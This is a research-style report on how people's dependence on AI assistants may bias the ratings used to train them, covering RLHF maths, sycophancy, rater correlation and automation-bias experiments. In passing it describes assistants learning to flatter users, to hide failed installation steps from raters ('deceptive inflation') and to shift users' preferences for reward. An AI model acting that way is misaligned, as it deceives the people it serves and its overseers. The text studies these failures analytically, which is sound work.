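# How user reliance on AI assistants affects the human feedback used to train them

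## How people's ratings train assistants, and what it means to depend on one

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text. At that stage, a model can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further, partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of the model's answers. These judgments come from paid raters and from customers who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

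Many of the people who rate assistants' answers now use assistants themselves to write, look things up and make decisions, and some find it hard to manage without one. If that changes how they judge answers, it could also change the models trained on their ratings.

### From a judgment to a changed model

The standard method for training assistants on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect judgments, fit a reward model to them, and train the assistant with the reward model's scores. Developers repeat the cycle as the assistant changes.

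Suppose someone in a cabin at 3,000 meters asks why their pasta is still hard after the cooking time on the packet. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is short and correct: water boils at about 90°C at that height, so pasta takes longer to cook. Answer B is longer and friendlier but wrong. According to it, water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains and seals the outside of the pasta. A paid rater reads both and marks one as better. The two answers and the rater's choice make up one record of preference data.

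The reward model is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices. The usual formula linking the two is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. If 80 of 100 raters pick A, the gap that best fits their choices is ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points in A's favor. If only 40 pick A, the best fit puts B ahead by about 0.4. In practice a pair may get only one or a few judgments, and the reward model has to generalize across thousands of different pairs. It won't learn much about pasta that way. It will learn that raters tended to choose confident answers, say, or long ones, or correct ones where they could tell.

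In the last step, the assistant writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI describes its own procedure similarly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with reward signals from several sources. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, which limits how much training can change the model to raise its score.

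The assistant learns from a reward model that stands in for people's approval, and nobody in this process tells it facts such as the boiling point of water. Casper and colleagues point out that an assistant can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate well. One of their examples is a confident tone, which can earn a wrong answer a higher rating than it deserves.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can train a model in a similar way, but they carry different information. The user sees only one answer, often has a personal stake in it, and chooses whether to rate it. Developers can train a reward model to predict these ratings. OpenAI added a reward signal based on them to an April 2025 update of its model GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Ratings can also influence which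 models are released without being used in training. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and considers their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage when deciding whether to release it.

OpenAI tells customers on a help page that rating a single answer can add the whole conversation to the training data, even if they have opted out of training.

### What human feedback does in 2026

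Early RLHF systems relied mostly on feedback from people. Developers now combine human feedback with written specifications, feedback from AI models, and tasks that a computer can check.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a written description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target to train toward and evaluate against. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the company also removed most of the style rules.

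Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are AI feedback, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines as judgments an AI makes based on human-written principles, to replace or supplement human judgments.

Some tasks can be graded without human ratings. For example, a program can be run against tests, and the answer to a calculation can be checked. OpenAI says its Model Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations, and that current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. But the company also says this approach has limits, because mathematics has objective criteria for success, whereas what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and values.

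AI laboratories still collect and use people's judgments. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by two Anthropic researchers and two outside researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic says it uses workers from outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

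OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models, but does not list ratings separately. The interactions all came from OpenAI's other products, not from GPT-6 Astra itself. People who use one generation of assistants thus help train the next, and habits of judgment they formed with the old one could influence that training.

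The weight given to human ratings relative to the other signals is not public. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to its "grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify who or what does the grading. People's ratings probably matter most where no test can settle the answer, as with tone, personal advice, or how firmly to disagree with someone. Unfortunately, these are also subjects on which people hand over personal decisions to assistants. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form distorted beliefs or outsource value judgments, and found that the potential for this was concentrated in non-technical areas such as relationships and health. AI feedback may have the same problem, since the model that gives it may itself have been trained on human ratings.

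### Reliance, dependence and related terms

Several terms describe people's use of assistants, and they overlap enough to cause trouble.

| Term | Meaning | What a researcher would record |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on an assistant's output, whether or not that is wise | How often people take its advice |
| Overreliance | Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong | The share of wrong answers that people accept |
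| Automation bias | A tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment | Mistakes with wrong advice, compared with mistakes under no advice |
| Cognitive offloading | Handing mental work to an outside aid | How much of a task people pass on |
| Dependence | A lasting state in which a person struggles to decide or function without the assistant | How people cope when they lose access |
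| Favorable attitude to AI | Liking AI or expecting good of it | Answers to a questionnaire |

Of the terms in the table, only dependence concerns what happens when the assistant is absent. An accountant who has an assistant write all her routine letters, but could still write them herself, relies on it and offloads work to it without depending on it. A person can overrely on an assistant the first time they use it, by believing a wrong answer. Attitude can vary independently of everything else in the table. Someone who resents AI may be unable to finish a report without it, and an enthusiast may check every line it writes.

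None of these states is bad by definition. Sharma and colleagues give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. They count that as a lost skill but not as disempowerment, because the person's beliefs, values and actions remain sound. They likewise consider deference harmful only when it leads to distorted beliefs, or to judgments or actions that conflict with the person's own values. For training, though, whether dependence harms a user is a separate question from whether it makes their ratings less reliable, since a user might be happy to depend on an assistant and still miss its errors, or suffer from the dependence and still judge answers well.

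Researchers often measure one of these things, and others then cite the result as evidence of another. An experiment in which newcomers accept wrong advice demonstrates overreliance, and perhaps automation bias if a comparison group does better without the advice. It can't show that months of use make people worse at the task. A survey that links enthusiasm for AI to generous ratings measures attitude. Even the large study of Claude conversations has this limit, because it classified conversations, not people. Some users in it repeatedly asked "what should I say" and used the assistant's messages word for word. That looks like dependence, but a transcript can't show how the same person manages without the assistant.

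### Three people who might distort the data

A user who takes most of her work decisions to an assistant may occasionally rate its answers with a thumbs up or down. She may no longer work through problems herself, which would leave her little to check the answers against. But she also knows the tool well, asks it better questions than a beginner would and probably gets better answers, so her high ratings may be deserved. The developer may not be able to tell that she is dependent. Anthropic, for example, detaches thumbs feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with the user's other conversations, so a rating includes no record of how heavily the user relies on Claude.

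A paid rater who leans on an assistant in private life is in a different position, because at work he compares two answers under instructions and is expected to find fault. His private habit may still carry over into the job, even though the job is meant to suppress it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says these workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs and recent holders of advanced degrees. Most of them have probably used an assistant, but that is a guess. Casper and colleagues collect raters' nationality, age, race and sex from OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers, but not their reliance on assistants. Both papers date from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when there was little reason to ask about private dependence on a chatbot.

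Some raters paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge workers increasingly outsource their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight. A rater need not depend on AI, or even like it, to do this, because raters are often paid per example and the shortcut saves time. The developer then receives AI feedback labeled as human, from a model it did not choose and with instructions it did not write.

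Evidence about one of these groups applies poorly to the others. Even if customers who depend on an assistant give it too many thumbs-up ratings, that doesn't show that paid raters with the same habits will pick the worse of two answers. Neither finding would show how many raters have an AI do the rating for them.

### Three claims, and what each needs

The worry is that people who depend on an AI assistant give inflated ratings, miss more errors, and judge less independently. No known study traces the whole path from a person's dependence to a changed model, so each step needs its own evidence.

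An inflated rating is one higher than the answer's quality warrants. To show that dependence inflates ratings, a researcher needs a measure of quality that does not come from the rater, and a comparison of how dependent people and others rate the same answers. If a rater adds one point to every answer, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the behavior that training rewards. Inflation becomes harmful when the extra point goes mainly to certain kinds of answer, such as flattering ones or ones that make a decision for the user.

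The measure for missed errors is the error detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater recognizes as wrong. The baseline is already poor. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people evaluating model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Since raters already miss many errors, a study of heavy assistant users has to show that dependence lowers their detection rate, not just that they miss errors. The misses must also favor one kind of answer, because raters who pick at random when they can't tell which answer is wrong add noise, which mostly makes training less efficient. If they instead pick the more polished answer, they teach the reward model to prefer polish.

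Independence matters because developers pool raters' judgments in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. Ten raters who each consult the same assistant before choosing may provide little more information than one. Errors can be alike for other reasons too. Casper and colleagues mention that asking raters to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. So the comparison has to show that dependence on an assistant makes errors more alike than shared instructions and common misconceptions already do.

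From this point on, all three claims require that the affected raters supply enough of the data to matter and that the reward model learn their pattern. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF assumes, among other things, that raters recognize good performance and that reward models represent raters' preferences faithfully. If dependence undermines the raters' judgment, a faithful reward model will reproduce their mistakes. Other signals might still outweigh the distortion. Whether code passes a software test, for example, does not depend on who liked it, and OpenAI attributes a model's final behavior to the whole set of reward signals and their relative weights. If the other signals do not outweigh the distortion, the assistant's answers should get worse, and researchers would need a measure that does not depend on the same raters to establish that.

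## How biased ratings distort what a model learns

If we know how raters are biased, we can calculate what a reward model will learn from their ratings and which answers training will then favor. The calculation doesn't establish whether people who depend on AI assistants have such a bias, or how large it is, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

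### Generous raters

The formula in the previous section, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that raters prefer one answer, is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a rater likes everything an assistant writes and mentally adds a bonus c to every answer. Her choices then follow

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A + c) - (r_B + c)]}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

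The bonus cancels out, so she picks A exactly as often as a stern rater with the same tastes. Raters who compare answers therefore do not have to give consistent absolute ratings, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. This helps because some people rate much more generously than others. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which examines ratings of emotional text in several languages, three annotators gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35.

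Users give a thumbs up or down to one answer at a time, so their general leniency can't be cancelled out by subtracting the score of a second answer. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models yes-or-no ratings by giving each user a hidden threshold and having them approve of anything above it, so some users approve of most items and others approve of few.

Suppose one group of users approves of 90% of replies and another approves of 60%, and neither cares whether a reply validates them or corrects them. If the generous group gets every validating reply and the strict group gets every corrective one, validating replies will have a 30-point higher approval rate in the pooled data, even though no user prefers them. If the generous group instead gets 80% of the validating replies and 20% of the corrective ones, the approval rates are 84% and 66%, an 18-point gap. If both groups get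 the same mix of validating and corrective replies, the gap disappears.

A reward model has some protection against this, because its input includes the conversation as well as the reply. If the conversation reveals that the user rates generously, the reward model can attribute part of the approval to the conversation, and that part of the score cancels out when training compares several replies to the same message. The protection fails when something outside the reward model's input, such as a saved user profile, affects both the reply and the rating. It can also fail if the reward model predicts ratings from cues other than the reply's quality. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so reward models could predict ratings well by detecting the use instead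 of judging the reply. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

Who chooses to rate also matters. *USM* (2024), a study of surveys in a recommendation system, found that users who were more willing to answer had higher estimated scores than those who were less willing. If dependent users both rate more often and approve more readily, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data will overrepresent them. This would still do little harm unless the replies they received also differed from those other users received.

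### A bonus for one kind of answer

A rater's bias toward agreeable answers does not cancel out when the rater compares two answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias reaches the reward model. They consider messages in which the user expresses a false belief, and pair each answer that agrees with each answer that corrects the user. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its wins to its losses. If the average over all these pairs is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score. This result is exact if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, and approximate if the misfit is small compared with the bias.

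A reward model may not favor agreement even when raters choose it more often than correction. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is clearly better. They then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about -0.09, so the reward model leans toward correction. If the raters become a little less alert and choose agreement 5% of the time in the tenth pair, the average rises to about +0.07 and the reward model leans toward agreement. A small loss of vigilance on the clearest cases can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if raters judge the other pairs as before.

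Training then magnifies the lean. In the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A weak penalty turns a small difference in score into a large difference in behavior. But the effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, since there is little for training to make more common.

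To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The raters behind those reward models may or may not have depended on assistants, so the result supports the claim that rewards shape a model's behavior but leaves open whether dependence affects ratings.

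The same paper conjectures that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception. Thumbs data always comes from the person who wrote the message, while paid raters often judge replies to messages that someone else wrote.

### Missed errors

Now suppose that answer A is correct and that its rival, B, contains an error but is more polished. Let d be the error detection rate. Raters who see the error prefer A 95% of the time. Those who miss it prefer A only 30% of the time, because B reads better. The correct answer then wins with probability

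$$0.95d + 0.30(1 - d) = 0.3 + 0.65d$$

The table shows the effect on the scores and on the trained model. The last column assumes that the model initially gave A and B equally often and that λ is 0.5.

| Error detection rate | Correct answer wins | Score gap in its favor | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.52 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.24 | 62% |
| 0.31 | 50% | about 0 | 50% |
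| 0.2 | 43% | -0.28 | 36% |

When the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the correct answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks by more than four fifths. Below a detection rate of about 0.31, training rewards the wrong answer.

The result depends heavily on the 30% figure. If raters who miss the error choose at random, the correct answer wins with probability 0.5 + 0.45d, which is never below half.

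The 95% figure may be optimistic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), factual errors lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did, so a rater who notices an error may not penalize it much.

The share of judgments that comes from dependent raters also matters. If independent raters detect 80% of errors and dependent ones 20%, the pooled rate drops below 0.31 only when dependent raters supply more than about 82% of the judgments. Below that share, they still make the reward model less sensitive to errors of this kind. To place itself in the table, a developer needs an estimate of d for its own raters, which it could get by deliberately inserting errors into the responses they rate.

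### Errors that the rater cannot see

Raters can't detect some errors because they don't see all of the assistant's work. When an assistant runs commands or searches the web, for example, the rater judges a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns in this situation. It assumes that the rater forms a belief about the unseen part and prefers whichever attempt seems better given that belief. Under these assumptions, standard RLHF produces a model that does what looks best to the rater.

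In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The assistant can run the second installation normally, which logs an error message if it fails, run it with error messages switched off, or skip it. When the log contains nothing about the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error message, and training will teach the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the result more than they would under the best policy, and the assistant gets a better rating because of it.

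Too much suspicion from raters can also distort what a model learns. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the rater suspects that a silent assistant has skipped the work. The assistant learns to produce long logs to prove that it did the job, even though the rater would rather not read them. The paper's term for this is overjustification. The paper's central theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In those cases, a model that is optimal according to the rater's judgments but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal model.

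This theory represents trust as the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure, but it does not include dependence. Depending on an assistant pushes training toward hidden errors if it makes people assume that silence means nothing went wrong, but it improves their ratings if it makes them better at guessing what the assistant did.

A developer that knew what raters believed could account for those beliefs in training. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that was given the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF never produced the best behavior, while the modified version did in three of the four simulations. In the fourth, the modified version still led to hidden errors, because the rater's choices were consistent with more than one set of goals and more data could not distinguish between them. Real raters' beliefs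 are also much harder to specify than an artificial rater's. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work with a more general mathematical treatment of people's beliefs about an AI's behavior.

### Why more raters may not help

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would provide as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. For n raters whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

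$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 9. If opinion on a pair of answers is evenly split, 100 independent raters would typically estimate that split to within 5 percentage points, while nine would typically be off by about 17. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

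*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to raters who work in groups under the same conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of raters is about 48. The paper is about raters under stress, but the arithmetic would be the same for raters who use the same assistant. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the 0.1 in this example is also an assumption.

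Research on AI judges suggests how correlated ratings might be when raters paste answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. These were different models, so raters who all consulted the same one would presumably agree even more.

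Correlation between raters' errors reduces precision, which is a different problem from a shared lean in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show this with an example in which 20% of judgments come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The pooled preference moves by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, whether the raters' errors are correlated or independent. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this shift.

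The effect of shared errors on the reward model depends on how they are distributed across questions. Suppose an assistant has misinformed all the raters about a thousand facts, such as the boiling point of water, in ways that favor no particular style of answer. Having more raters per question won't fix these mistakes, but they may partly cancel in the reward model across many questions. If the raters have instead all learned from the assistant to trust a confident tone, their errors favor confident answers on every question, and adding raters or questions won't remove them.

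Checking whether raters agree does not solve this either. *JABER* (2026), a method for combining human and AI labels, allows for the possibility that agreement reflects a shared bias instead of a correct label. In an experiment reported in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of replies, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 70.9% and 71.0%. Individual disagreement did little damage, as the theory predicts. But the test used the annotators' consensus as the right answer, so it could not have detected an error that all three shared.

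### Raters who differ in hidden ways

Training data rarely records who depends on an assistant. Such dependence is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

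This rule counts how many people prefer an answer and mostly ignores how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention a grant for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for everyone else. The answer that mentions it is then 3.2 points better on average, but loses four out of five comparisons. In the same way, a majority who mildly prefer to have decisions made for them could outvote a minority who are badly harmed by this.

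Hidden differences are harmless if they add random variation of the same kind to every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters (given mild conditions on the variation). Dependence would break this condition if it changed the ratings of some answers more than others. *Two Emojis of Difference* reports both kinds of variation. Its annotators varied in generosity, which comparisons would have removed, but they also disagreed about which systems were better. Once the analysis allowed for that disagreement, the apparent differences in quality between systems were no longer statistically significant.

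Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. As a partial remedy, they proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters' judgments depend on something hidden. They tested the approach on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

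The remedy works only while raters still disagree. When a minority of raters depend on AI assistants and judge differently from the rest, the range widens, so the developer has a warning. But once nearly all raters share the habit, the range narrows again and the reward model looks more certain than before.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

The discussion so far has assumed that raters' tastes stay fixed while the model learns from them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, an assistant's actions can change the person who evaluates it, and the person may then score the same action differently than before.

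In one example, an AI system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video and rates it -100, but after watching it he likes them and rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to a positive total from the third step onward. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them is therefore rewarded for influencing him, even though he would not have wanted this before he saw the first video.

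In a less dramatic case, a user wants to learn to write her own letters, so she gives low ratings to an assistant that writes them for her. After months of accepting its letters anyway, she may no longer want to learn, and may rate it highly for the same behavior. Her later rating is sincere, and she isn't misjudging the letter. Whether that rating should count depends on whether her earlier or later wishes have more authority, which ratings alone can't determine.

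Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards reduces but does not eliminate the incentive to influence people. Influence has less time to increase the rewards, but a system that optimizes only for the next reward will still choose clickbait, because it gets an immediate click and loses the reader's trust only later. Retraining on new ratings may not help either, since a person whose preferences have changed will rate according to the new ones.

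Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, among them satisfying the person's initial preferences, their final ones, and those they would have developed without the AI. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having the AI do nothing, and in some of their examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

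### When the loop amplifies itself

If assistants change their users and users' ratings change assistants, a small bias could grow with each generation of models. A simple calculation shows when. Let b be the model's tilt toward, say, validating answers, and let s be the tilt that raters would add in each generation even if assistants had no effect on them. Then

$$b_{\text{next}} = s + g\,b$$

where g is the share of the present tilt that comes back through the loop. It is the product of three effects: how much more dependent a tilted model makes people, how strongly dependence tilts their ratings, and how strongly training passes that tilt on.

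If g is below 1, the tilt settles at s/(1 - g), which is twice s when g = 0.5 and ten times s when g = 0.9. A one-off disturbance, such as a single bad batch of ratings, dies out. If g is 1 or more, the tilt keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it. Strong amplification in training is not enough by itself to bring g to 1. If training tripled the tilt in the ratings and the other two effects were 0.5 and 0.4, g would be 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If dependence doesn't tilt ratings at all, g is zero, however dependent people become.

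Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, derived an exact threshold for a related loop, in which beliefs circulate instead of ratings. One AI and N - 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy measurements and also listen to the AI, which forms its view from theirs. They treat its view as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, the group ends up confident in something false whenever

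$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

At or below 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the value above 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of people both make false beliefs less likely to take over. Putting an assistant's hundreds of millions of users into this formula therefore doesn't show that false beliefs are certain to prevail.

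*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. It calls a model stable if retraining it on the data its use produces gives back the same model. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard proofs that repeated retraining reaches a stable model require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that RLHF generally fails this requirement, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the assistant. If so, these proofs don't guarantee that repeated RLHF will reach a stable model, though it still might. A stable model also isn't necessarily a good one, since its users may simply have adapted to it.

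Whether repeated training amplifies a model's traits depends on how developers retrain it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when a model was repeatedly trained to imitate its own outputs, its traits mostly persisted or faded. Repeated training on preferences that rewarded a trait could amplify it, but the amplification disappeared when each cycle started again from the initial model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that fresh data from outside the loop can also stabilize retraining. However, if the previous assistant has changed how people judge answers, they will bring those habits to the next round of ratings even if developers start again from an old model.

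## Experiments on catching errors and judging independently

Psychologists studied people's trust in computers long before chatbots existed, often with pilots in mind. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only the instruments did better.

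Researchers in this field distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the computer did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite better evidence. People who rate an AI assistant's answers can make both. If an answer about two medicines fails to mention that they interact dangerously and the rater doesn't notice, the rater makes an error of omission. If the answer gives a wrong dose and the rater approves it despite having the package leaflet at hand, the rater makes an error of commission.

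*Automation*, a report from the same research program, compared performance on identical events with and without a decision aid. The aid caused errors of omission, so general carelessness can't explain them. But it modestly improved performance when it worked properly, so whether people do better with an aid depends partly on how often it fails.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. That is discouraging for AI developers, who use written instructions to keep their raters alert. The finding may apply less to paid raters, however, because they only have to judge, while a pilot has to check the computer and fly the plane at the same time. Recent experiments with AI assistants are closer to the rater's situation, though most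 ask people to answer questions with an assistant's help, not to rate its answers.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants with access to AI had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle, with a short explanation each time. The three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total.

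In the first experiment, people without an assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. The figure was 71% for people with an assistant that was right and 32% for people with one that was wrong. Participants who asked the assistant about a puzzle followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

Accounts of this research give two figures for how often people followed wrong answers. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), a news story, gives 80%, the result of the first experiment. The other figure, 73%, is the same measure pooled over all three experiments, including one in which some participants received money and feedback for being right. In the pooled data, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

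Both figures count only the puzzles on which the participant opened the chat, so they overstate how often the assistant misled people. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles with a wrong assistant, and they asked for and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the assistant gave the wrong answer that people find tempting anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage, equal to about 14 fewer correct answers per 100 puzzles.

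Relying on the assistant slightly improved people's overall accuracy in this experiment. Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, the average of 71% and 32% is still above the 46% that people achieved alone. That may be a good tradeoff for someone who just wants answers, but it isn't for a rater, because developers are supposed to learn from human feedback which answers are wrong, and those are the ones on which the assistant made people less accurate.

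Shaw and Nave call the behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they measure it by whether a participant's final answer matches the assistant's wrong one, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Both would probably fail to mark the answer as wrong on a rating form, but different remedies might help each.

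Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall detectably when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% greater odds of a correct answer. A developer could therefore learn something from asking raters how sure they are, but could not rely on low confidence to identify the cases where an assistant had misled the raters.

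People who trusted AI more were more easily misled. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just used the assistant a lot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often.

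### Fewer admissions of ignorance

A person who can't judge an answer can also say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when they have an AI's answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

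In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a second experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. The extra answers were mostly wrong. In a third experiment, AI access reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% of questions, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

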